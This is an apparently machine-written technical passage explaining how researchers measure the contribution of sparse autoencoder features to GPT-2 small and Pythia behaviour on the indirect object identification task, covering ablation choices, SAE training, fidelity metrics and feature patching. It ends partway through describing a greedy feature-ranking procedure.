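# Measuring how much individual sparse autoencoder features contribute to a language model's task behaviour

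## The task, the model and what it means for a feature to contribute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one place, such as a layer, for one piece of text. Many features have a meaning that people can recognise. For example, one may fire on apostrophes and another on words beginning with "w". A recognisable meaning doesn't show that the model relies on the feature for a particular task, so researchers test this by changing the feature inside the running model and measuring how the model's performance changes. Much of this work uses a simple task about names, called indirect object identification, and small open models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-2 small and EleutherAI's Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

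### How GPT-2 small computes a prediction

GPT-2 small cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. (The vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.) The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in terms of a residual stream, and most work on features follows it. The residual stream at a token position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless later layers cancel it by adding its negative. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher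 can isolate what one component added and subtract it.

Attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, move information from one position to another. At each token, a head assigns that token and the earlier ones weights that sum to 1, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. The MLP processes each position separately. Its single hidden layer consists of units called neurons, usually four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

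After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them to get probabilities for the next token.

### Why neurons and heads make awkward units

Neurons and heads tend to have several functions, which is a problem for the obvious approach of removing them to find out what matters for a task. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call neurons polysemantic if they activate in several unrelated contexts. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a sequence on some text, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and the acronym of earlier words on other text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in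 *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by hand and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated roles. The figure is rough because what counts as "unrelated" is a judgement call, but it would have to be very wrong for most heads to have a single role.

Removing an attention head that has several functions disrupts all of them at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that the result therefore shows that the head is important, but not which of its functions is. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even worse units of analysis, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but different coordinates.

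The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a feature is a direction in activation space. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, so when one feature fires, others seem to fire a little.

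Their simplest demonstration is a tiny network that has to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely present, it stored more of them, at angles to each other. Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature firing at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A small negative offset followed by a cut-off at zero removes a false reading of that size. If both neighbours of a feature fire together, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and may survive the cut-off, but this is rare when features are sparse.

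*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that, in theory, a layer can store exponentially many features and keep them readable, as long as few are active at once. It is less settled whether models trained on real text use this capacity. *Representational Capacity* (2026) takes SAEs as direct evidence that they do, since SAEs have extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations have far fewer dimensions than that. The number of features is not enough to show this, because researchers fix the size of the dictionary before training, and a dictionary with millions of entries contains more directions than dimensions whatever the model is doing. The interpretability of so many entries is better evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes superposition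 in large language models as a hypothesis. Researchers can measure what a feature contributes whether or not the hypothesis is true, because they only need a direction they can change and an output they can score.

### The task and its score

Indirect object identification (IOI) asks a model to continue a sentence such as:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to

The correct continuation is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). The two occurrences of "John" are S1 and S2, and the final "to", where the model has to predict a name, is END. The first two names can also be swapped ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to") without changing the answer. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) labels the original order ABB and the swapped order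 BAB, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. A good test set needs both orders, because a model that always repeats the first name would answer every ABB prompt correctly.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI sentences made from 15 templates and found that it ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time. The average probability of IO was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a book to". Accuracy is lower under scoring rules that count those other words as wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, had the model write a continuation and accepted it only if the first word was the correct name. GPT-2 small was correct on 79.7% of their 300 prompts, which were built from somewhat different materials.

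Most experiments on IOI use neither kind of accuracy. They use the logit difference:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S})$$

The logit difference equals the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary" over "John".

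Accuracy changes only when an answer flips. If removing a component lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2, the model still gives "Mary" the higher logit and its accuracy stays the same, even though the component contributed substantially. Makelov and colleagues therefore prefer the logit difference, which detects components that contribute consistently but don't decide the answer on their own.

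The logit difference also has advantages over the plain probability of the right name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head makes "Mary" more probable without helping to choose between Mary and John, and the subtraction removes its effect from the score. Apart from the final rescaling, the logit difference is also a linear function of the residual stream, so the amount one component adds to it doesn't depend on what the others have added. In contrast, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) reports that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

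Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that the logit difference can rise just because the wrong name's logit fell. If an altered prompt has made the model confident in "John", the wrong name, almost any damage to the model will push its predictions towards uniformity and so improve the score. The remedy is to look at the two logits separately as well.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues also proposed a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to solve the task. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that carries out a behaviour, and this one consists of 26 attention heads. Its algorithm is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

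The computation starts at S2, the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from S2 to S1 and detect that the token has occurred before. Induction heads detect the same repetition in a different way. They usually continue repeated patterns, promoting B after "A B ... A". In IOI they attend from S2 to the token just after S1, where other heads have copied information about S1.

S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), move this information from S2 to END, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The three name movers, in layers 9 and 10, copy into the output whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary".

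Two different signals pass through the S-inhibition heads: the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first stood. To separate them, Wang and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The resulting logit difference came close to

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for an unrelated one. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. Anyone looking for IOI features should expect some that encode "the first name is the repeated one" as well as some that encode "John".

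A test on new sentences supports the importance of duplicate detection. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the subject above the indirect object 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting an extra mention of the subject did not cause a similar increase.

Two other groups of heads complicate any measurement. Negative name movers write *against* the name they attend to and lower the logit difference. Backup name movers do little unless the name movers are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than they had expected. Eight backup name movers had taken over the copying, and the negative name movers were lowering the logit difference by less.

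The circuit explains the behaviour well but not completely. With every head outside it disabled, it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. But a search for difficult cases found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, which is nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

### An activation as a sum of features

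SAEs offer a finer unit than the head. Given an activation $x$, an SAE that training has fitted to that place in the model splits it up as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $d_i$ is a unit vector giving the direction of one feature. The feature activation $f_i(x)$ is a non-negative number that measures how strongly feature $i$ fires on this token, and it is zero for most features on most tokens. The bias $b$ is the same for every input. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE does not reconstruct, and including it makes the equation exact.

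Setting feature $i$ to a new value $v$ gives the edited activation

$$x' = x + (v - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The other features, the bias and the error term stay unchanged. Some experiments replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which drops the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ and any information about the task it contains. If such a run is compared with the untouched model, the effect attributed to the feature includes the effect of losing that information. A fair comparison uses two runs that both keep the error term or both drop it.

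### What a contribution is

To ask how much a feature contributes is to ask a counterfactual question: how much worse would the model have done if this feature had taken another value? For a task metric $m$, such as the logit difference, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$C_i = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\, m(p) - m(p;\ f_i \leftarrow v) \,\big]$$

where the average runs over a set of prompts $p$, and $f_i \leftarrow v$ means that the model runs with the feature set to $v$ at chosen token positions. A positive contribution means that removing the feature lowers the score, so the feature supports the right answer. A feature that acts as the negative name movers do has a negative contribution. Many papers report the change in the metric after the intervention, which is the same number with the opposite sign.

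A feature's measured contribution depends on every part of the question being asked. Zhang and Nanda showed this for the choice of metric when studying attention heads, and the same applies to features. They ran GPT-2 small on altered prompts and restored one head's original output at a time. Both negative name movers stood out when they measured the effect by logit difference, but only one did when they used the probability of the right name. That probability was already down to 0.03 on the altered prompts, so a harmful head could barely lower it further.

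The choice of prompts matters just as much. In the same study, logit difference detected just one of the three name movers when only S2 was altered, whereas almost every method detected all three when S1 and IO were altered instead. A comparison between two prompts can only reveal components that respond to the difference between them. Replacing Mary with Alice throughout the sentence tests where the model stores the name, but not how it detects that a name is repeated.

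Token position matters because the same information sits at different tokens at different layers. For example, removing a feature at S2 that marks the name as a repeat should deprive all four S-inhibition heads of their input if it is removed before layer 7. Removing it at the same token after layer 8 is too late to affect any of those heads, so any contribution it still has runs through some other path.

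The choice of replacement value can determine the measured contribution. Suppose this repeat-marking feature fires at strength 5 on every IOI prompt. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which removes the information. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over IOI prompts, which is also 5, so nothing changes and the measured contribution is zero. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with attention heads, so they took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats. Patching, which replaces the feature activation with its value on another prompt, can have the same problem. The BAB version of the sentence also repeats a name, so patching from it would leave the feature at 5.

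Wang and colleagues found zero ablation of attention heads noisy, and they considered zero an arbitrary value because later parts of the model may depend on a head's average output. Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature because it means the feature is absent, as it is on most text. But the edited activation may still be one that the model never produces by itself.

The name movers are the clearest example of how a head's measured contribution depends on whether downstream heads can respond. With the other heads held at their original outputs, changing a single name mover greatly reduced the logit difference. When later heads could respond, knocking out all three name movers reduced it by 5%. The first experiment measures the direct effect, and the second measures the total effect after the model has compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case of milder compensation, in which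 backup components made up about 70% of what the removed one had supplied.

Compensation also means that the contributions of individual features may not sum to their joint contribution. If either of two features is enough to produce a logit difference of 3, removing one has no effect and removing both lowers the difference by 3. If both are necessary, removing either one lowers it by 3, and so does removing both. By contrast, restoring one feature in a run that lacks both raises the difference if either feature is enough, but has no effect if both are necessary. $C_i$ measures the effect of removing a feature from the model, not the effect the feature could have alone.

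A feature's contribution can't be inferred from how strongly it fires. A feature may fire at strength 20 and contribute nothing because its direction has no effect on later layers, while one that fires at 1 along the direction separating "Mary" from "John" shifts the answer. A feature's contribution also differs from how well it predicts whether the model will succeed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a feature that fired about 56 times as strongly on average when GPT-2 small failed at IOI, yet setting it to zero did not restore the right answers. Conversely, a feature that fires at 5 on every prompt is useless for predicting which prompts the model will get right, but the model may still be unable to do the task without it.

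## Training a feature dictionary on a small language model

A feature's measured contribution depends on how its dictionary was trained. Researchers usually train the SAE to reconstruct the model's activations on ordinary text with few features active at a time, and only afterwards look for the features that matter to a task such as IOI.

### Encoding, decoding and the loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into feature activations, and a decoder, which turns these into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. Cunningham and colleagues used one of the simplest designs:

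$$f = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top f = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $M$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and adds a bias for each feature. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature activation and adds up the results.

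Using one matrix for both the encoder and decoder halves the memory the SAE needs, but it assumes that the direction that detects a feature is also the direction that represents it. Cunningham and colleagues found that sharing the matrix didn't hurt the SAE on residual-stream activations but hurt it somewhat on MLP activations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained separate matrices. They also subtracted a learned bias from the activation before encoding and added it back after decoding. This bias is the constant $b$ in the decomposition of an activation.

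Training adjusts the matrix and the biases to make this loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\alpha$ makes the feature activations sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

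For example, suppose the activation is $x = (3, 4)$ and three features have directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose also that partway through training the encoder biases are −3.5, −3 and −1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

1. The dot products of $x$ with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. Adding the biases gives −0.5, 1 and 4.
2. The ReLU turns −0.5 into 0, so the feature activations are 0, 1 and 4.
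3. The decoder computes $1 \cdot (0, 1) + 4 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 4.2)$.
4. The error is $(0.6, -0.2)$, and its squared length is 0.40. The penalty is $0.1 \times (1 + 4) = 0.50$, so the loss is 0.90.

If the third feature fired alone at strength 5, the reconstruction would be exact and the loss would be just the penalty of 0.50. The first two features could also rebuild $x$ exactly by firing at 3 and 4, but the penalty would then be 0.70. The L1 penalty is thus lower for one well-placed feature than for two badly placed ones. Over millions of activations, training with this penalty moves the feature directions towards ones that can rebuild typical activations using only a few features at a time.

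The directions must have a fixed length for the penalty to encourage sparsity. Otherwise training could double $d_3$ to $(1.2, 1.6)$ and halve its activation to 2.5, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the penalty without making the activations sparser. Cunningham and colleagues therefore normalised every direction to length 1.

### The recipe on Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M over the Pile, a large public collection of text, and saved the activation vectors at one layer. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million of these vectors, going through them one to three times. They used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001. Each run took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card.

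Training took little enough compute that many settings could be tried. The dictionaries had between half and eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 256 to 4,096 features for Pythia-70M. The dictionaries later used to patch features on IOI prompts in Pythia-410M were trained on about 7 million activations.

When the researchers varied $\alpha$, the reconstruction error rose smoothly as the number of active features fell, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural number of features. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up an activation, but thought it would take many more experiments to confirm. If they are right, a feature's measured contribution also depends on the choice of $\alpha$.

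Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity on the Pile from 25 to 40. This increase indicates how much information the SAE loses. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The loss rose by $\ln(40/25) = 0.47$.

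Marks and colleagues later trained SAEs on about 2 billion tokens for each place in Pythia-70M, at least 40 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used. They covered 19 places: the token embeddings, and the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of the six layers. With 32,768 features per place, the SAEs have more than 600,000 features in total, for a model with 70 million parameters.

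Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE for every attention layer of GPT-2 small, each overnight on one A100 GPU. Each SAE reconstructs the concatenated outputs of a layer's 12 heads, before the layer mixes them and adds the result to the residual stream. Each feature's direction therefore divides into 12 pieces, one per head, and the length of a piece indicates how strongly that head contributes to the feature.

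Joseph Bloom trained SAEs on the residual stream entering each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, lists 24,576 features for the layer 6 SAE under the entry *6-RES-JB*.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. In the example above, two features were active. Researchers want to keep L0 low, but it's hard to train on directly because small changes in activations don't affect it. If a feature's activation falls from 4 to 3.9, the count stays the same, so there is no gradient. The L1 penalty replaces the count with a quantity that changes smoothly.

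A common measure of fidelity is the loss recovered. Researchers splice the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and compare the result with the untouched model and with a model in which the activation is zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zero scores 0%. Another measure, variance explained, compares the activation with its reconstruction without measuring how the reconstruction affects later layers.

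The table gives these figures for the main dictionaries in the small-model experiments. Ranges are across layers, and the rise in loss is the increase in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| SAEs | Model and place | Features per SAE | L0 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 256–4,096 | varies with $\alpha$ | loss rises by 0.47 at layer 2 |
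| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, attention outputs | 32,768 | 127–215 | 83–92% of variance; 93–99% of loss recovered; loss rises by 0.01–0.05 |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, MLP outputs | 32,768 | 5–160 | 85–99% of variance; 88–99% of loss recovered; loss rises by 0.06–0.15 |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 32,768 | 54–108 | 85–96% of variance; 92–97% of loss recovered; loss rises by 0.24–0.58 |
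| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 small, attention heads' outputs | 24,576 (49,152 at layers 5 and 7) | 3–21 | 76–99% of loss recovered |
| Bloom | GPT-2 small, residual stream entering each layer | 24,576 | 12–71 | 91–99% of variance; loss rises by up to about 0.3 |

Loss recovered is a poor way to compare SAEs trained on different parts of a model. At layer 2, Marks and colleagues report 93% for the attention output and 94% for the residual stream, yet the loss rises by 0.05 for the attention output and 0.55 for the residual stream. Each percentage is relative to how much the loss rises when the activations are zeroed. The reported figures put that rise at about 0.7 for the attention output and about 9 for the residual stream, where zeroing destroys nearly everything the model has computed. Kissane and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend reporting the raw losses as well.

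Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) report a more extreme case in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their 16-million-feature SAE, trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

They also point out that good scores on sparsity and reconstruction don't guarantee meaningful features. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could assign a separate feature to every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but its features would reveal nothing about how the activations are built.

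### How training choices change measured contributions

#### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes feature activations too small. In the example, suppose only the third feature fires, at strength $f$. The loss is then

$$(5 - f)^2 + 0.1 f$$

which is smallest at $f = 4.95$, even though the reconstruction is exact at 5. In general, a feature that fires alone ends up $\alpha/2$ below its true strength. Setting it to zero removes 4.95 units of the activation along its direction and leaves 0.05 in the error term, where later layers can still read it. The measured contribution is then slightly too low.

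The effect is worse for weak features. With the same penalty, a feature with a true strength of 0.2 fires at 0.15, a quarter weaker, and one with a true strength below 0.05 doesn't fire at all. Any contribution it makes to the task then counts toward the error term or other features. When several overlapping features are active, the loss is no longer a fixed amount per feature, but the penalty still causes the bias.

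Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They held the feature directions and each token's set of active features fixed, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, these strengths were on average higher than the ones the encoder produced.

Researchers have proposed several designs that avoid the problem:

- **Gated SAEs** use one computation to decide which features are active and another to estimate how strongly they fire. Sparsity pressure on the decision then needn't lower the strengths.
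- **TopK SAEs** keep the $k$ largest feature activations on each token and set the rest to zero. The number of active features is fixed in advance, so the loss needs no L1 penalty.
- **JumpReLU SAEs** set a value to zero if it is below a threshold $\theta$ and leave it unchanged otherwise, so with $\theta = 1$ a value of 0.9 becomes 0 and a value of 5 stays 5. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1 would also remove the 0.9, but it would turn the 5 into 4.

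Gao and colleagues compared these designs on GPT-2 small and found that all of them reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0. TopK did best overall, with Gated close behind. TopK activations were not systematically too small. Correcting the activation strengths in the ReLU SAEs closed only part of the gap to TopK, so the L1 penalty must also have led to worse directions or a worse choice of active features.

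TopK has its own drawback for measuring contributions, because whether a feature fires depends on how many others have larger values. If a feature has the 33rd-largest value on a token and $k$ is 32, its activation is zero and ablating it there has no effect, even though the same value would have been kept on a token where fewer features had larger values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly $k$ features for every token is probably not ideal.

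#### Dead features and the size of the dictionary

Some features stop firing during training and then receive no gradient, so they can't recover without intervention. When Gao and colleagues took no precautions, up to 90% of features died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Marks and colleagues instead periodically reset features that had not fired recently.

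A dead feature contributes nothing to any task, so a dictionary's size can overstate how many usable features it has. Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries for MLP activations had twice as many features as neurons, but fewer than half of those features fired often enough to interpret, which left fewer usable features than neurons.

Published figures for live features are hard to compare because papers use different tests. Gao and colleagues consider a feature dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, while Kissane and colleagues use 100,000 inputs. Marks and colleagues report that only 12 to 45% of their features are alive, but they count a feature as alive only if it fires at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would usually fail that test despite working normally.

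The number of live features also affects how finely the dictionary divides what the model represents. Cunningham and colleagues found three apostrophe features: one for apostrophes before "s", one for words such as "we'll" and one for words such as "don't". A smaller dictionary might have had a single apostrophe feature, and removing it would have affected all three kinds of prediction. A ranking of features by contribution therefore depends partly on how many features the dictionary uses to represent similar things.

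The training text matters for a similar reason. Reconstructing a signal that is important in IOI sentences but rare elsewhere does little to reduce the average loss on general text, so a dictionary trained on general text may have no feature for it. Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on IOI prompts alone.

#### Training for the effect on the output

Squared error weights all directions in activation space equally. An error of length 0.5 adds the same amount to the loss whether it lies along the direction that separates "Mary" from "John" or along one that has no effect on later layers. An SAE can therefore have a low reconstruction error and still leave out information the model uses.

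Braun and colleagues (2024) proposed end-to-end training as a solution. The SAE runs inside the language model during training, and the loss measures how far the model's output probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

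Here $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ without and with the SAE. Under this loss, a feature that has no effect on the output adds to the sparsity penalty and brings no benefit, so training should remove it. The average feature in such a dictionary would therefore probably have a larger effect than one from an SAE trained on squared error. That difference would be partly a result of how the features were selected, so it would not show that the model itself depends on fewer things. A reconstruction could also give the right output through different computations in the later layers, since the loss compares only the final output probabilities.

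### How concentrated a feature's effects are

A feature can have a large but diffuse effect on the output. If removing it shifts the scores of thousands of unrelated tokens, it will affect many tasks and explain little about any of them. Gao and colleagues developed a measure of how concentrated a feature's effects are and applied it to SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

They ablated the features on a token one at a time and recorded how much every logit changed, both at that position and at later ones, over 16 tokens in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $T = 16$ positions, this gives a list $\delta$ of $V \cdot T$ changes for each feature. The measure is

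$$\frac{1}{V \cdot T} \left( \frac{\sum_j |\delta_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}} \right)^2$$

The squared ratio acts as a count of affected logits. If $n$ logits change by the same amount $a$ and the others don't change, the numerator is $na$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{n}\,a$, so the squared ratio is $n$. Dividing by $V \cdot T$ turns the count into a fraction.

SAE features scored between 10% and 14%. Ablating single coordinates of the residual stream gave 60%, close to the 64% expected from random changes. Features are clearly more specific than coordinates, but each still affects far more than one word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 10% corresponds to about 5,000 tokens at every position.

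Effects became more concentrated as $k$, the number of active features per token, increased, but this trend reversed at $k = 512$. The residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so an SAE with $k = 512$ is hardly sparse, and many of its features fire on a large share of tokens. Below $k = 512$, increasing $k$ also made it harder to explain features by the text patterns on which they fire, so the dictionary with the most readable features may not be the one with the most specific effects.

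The measure doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because doubling every change leaves it the same. It also doesn't depend on which tokens are affected, so a feature that raised the logits of all names equally would score well despite contributing nothing to the logit difference.

### Certifying a model with an SAE spliced in

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask when a model that runs on SAE reconstructions can replace the original for analysis. They derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss that can be computed by running the model on the reconstructions. If this bound is low enough to be informative, they conclude that the SAE has preserved enough of what the original model uses to make predictions.

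The method first runs the SAE on a set of calibration text and collects every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest on a token. The spliced model may then use only features from this pool, and at most 64 of them per token. The bound is

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

where $R(M)$ is the average loss of the original model and $R(h)$ that of the spliced model. The term $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss that the SAE causes. The probability that new text needs a feature from outside the pool is $\eta$, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing when the pool contains every feature the text needs, and otherwise it changes the loss by at most $\Delta$, which gives the last term.

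Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary before computing the loss. They estimate each term on separate text and add margins for sampling error so the bound holds with 95% confidence.

They tested Bloom's layer 6 SAE for GPT-2 small. The loss was 7.19 bits for the original model and 7.39 with the SAE spliced in. With 2,000 samples, the bound was 9.18 bits, well below the 15.62 bits of a model that guesses uniformly. Most of the gap between 7.39 and 9.18 comes from the margins for sampling error, which add about 1.5 bits. Accuracy on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point or less, but GPT-2 small is close to chance on one of them, WinoGrande, so its accuracy there had little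 room to fall.

In another test, they kept the strengths of the active features but assigned them to the wrong directions, using the same random reassignment throughout. The change in loss grew substantially for all three models. The result therefore depends on the learned directions as well as on the number and strengths of the active features.

However, a bound can beat a uniform guess even when the SAE badly damages the model, as their results for Meta's Llama-3-8B show. With an SAE spliced in at layer 20, the loss rose from 5.29 to 8.73 bits and the model's top choice for the next token matched the original's only 36% of the time, yet the bound still counted as informative. At layers 4 to 16, the damage was too great for any amount of test data to produce an informative bound. Part of the damage may come from the test itself, because the Llama SAEs normally use 192 features per token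 and the test kept only 64. Bloom's layer 6 SAE uses about 50 on average, so the same limit affects it less.

The certificate also applies to average loss on web text, where IOI-like sentences are rare. An SAE could pass and still fail to reconstruct the signal that marks "John" as a repeated name, because that failure would barely change the average. Measuring the logit difference on the IOI prompts with and without the error term is more useful for an IOI experiment.

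## Patching features between prompts in Pythia-410M

Cunningham and colleagues used IOI to test how precisely their dictionaries isolate the information behind an answer. They changed the indirect object in a prompt, then counted how many features they had to copy from the changed prompt into the original before Pythia-410M's output matched its output on the changed prompt. They made these edits in the residual stream, mainly at layer 11 of 24.

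### The patch and its score

Each base prompt has a target prompt that differs only in the indirect object. If the base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the target might have "Alice" in place of "Mary". The researchers first run the model on the target and save its output and its feature activations at every token. They then run it on the base and replace the activation $x$ at each token with

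$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in F} \big(f_i^{\text{target}} - f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\, d_i$$

where $F$ is the set of features they have chosen to patch. The later layers run on the edited stream.

Suppose a "Mary" feature has an activation of 4 on the base prompt and 0 on the target prompt, while an "Alice" feature has activations of 0 and 5. Patching both features subtracts 4 units along the "Mary" direction and adds 5 along the "Alice" direction.

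Because the formula adds only differences, the base prompt's error term stays in $x$. If $F$ is empty, the model runs exactly as before, so any change in its output comes from the patched features. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure that decodes the edited features and adds back the reconstruction error. The paper also includes a check that patching between two identical texts does not change the output.

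The score is the KL divergence of the patched output from the target output. Unlike the logit difference, it covers the whole vocabulary. A patch that replaces "Mary" with "Alice" but also raises the probability of a verb would score well on logit difference but poorly on KL divergence. KL divergence suits this experiment because the aim is to make the model behave in every respect as it does on the target prompt.

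### Ranking features with ACDC

A dictionary four times as wide as Pythia-410M's residual stream has 4,096 features, and there are about $4 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose ten of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore searched greedily, using the ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed ACDC to find circuits of attention heads and MLPs (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). Their version treats the model as a graph and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with its value on an altered prompt, and it permanently deletes the connection if the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$. On a task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

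Cunningham and colleagues applied ACDC to a flat list of features. All the features sit at the same layer, so there are no connections between them to trace, and the method assumes that each one changes the divergence independently. The search then amounts to this:

1. Patch every feature to its target value.
2. Return one feature to its base value and measure how much the divergence rises, averaged over 50 IOI prompts.
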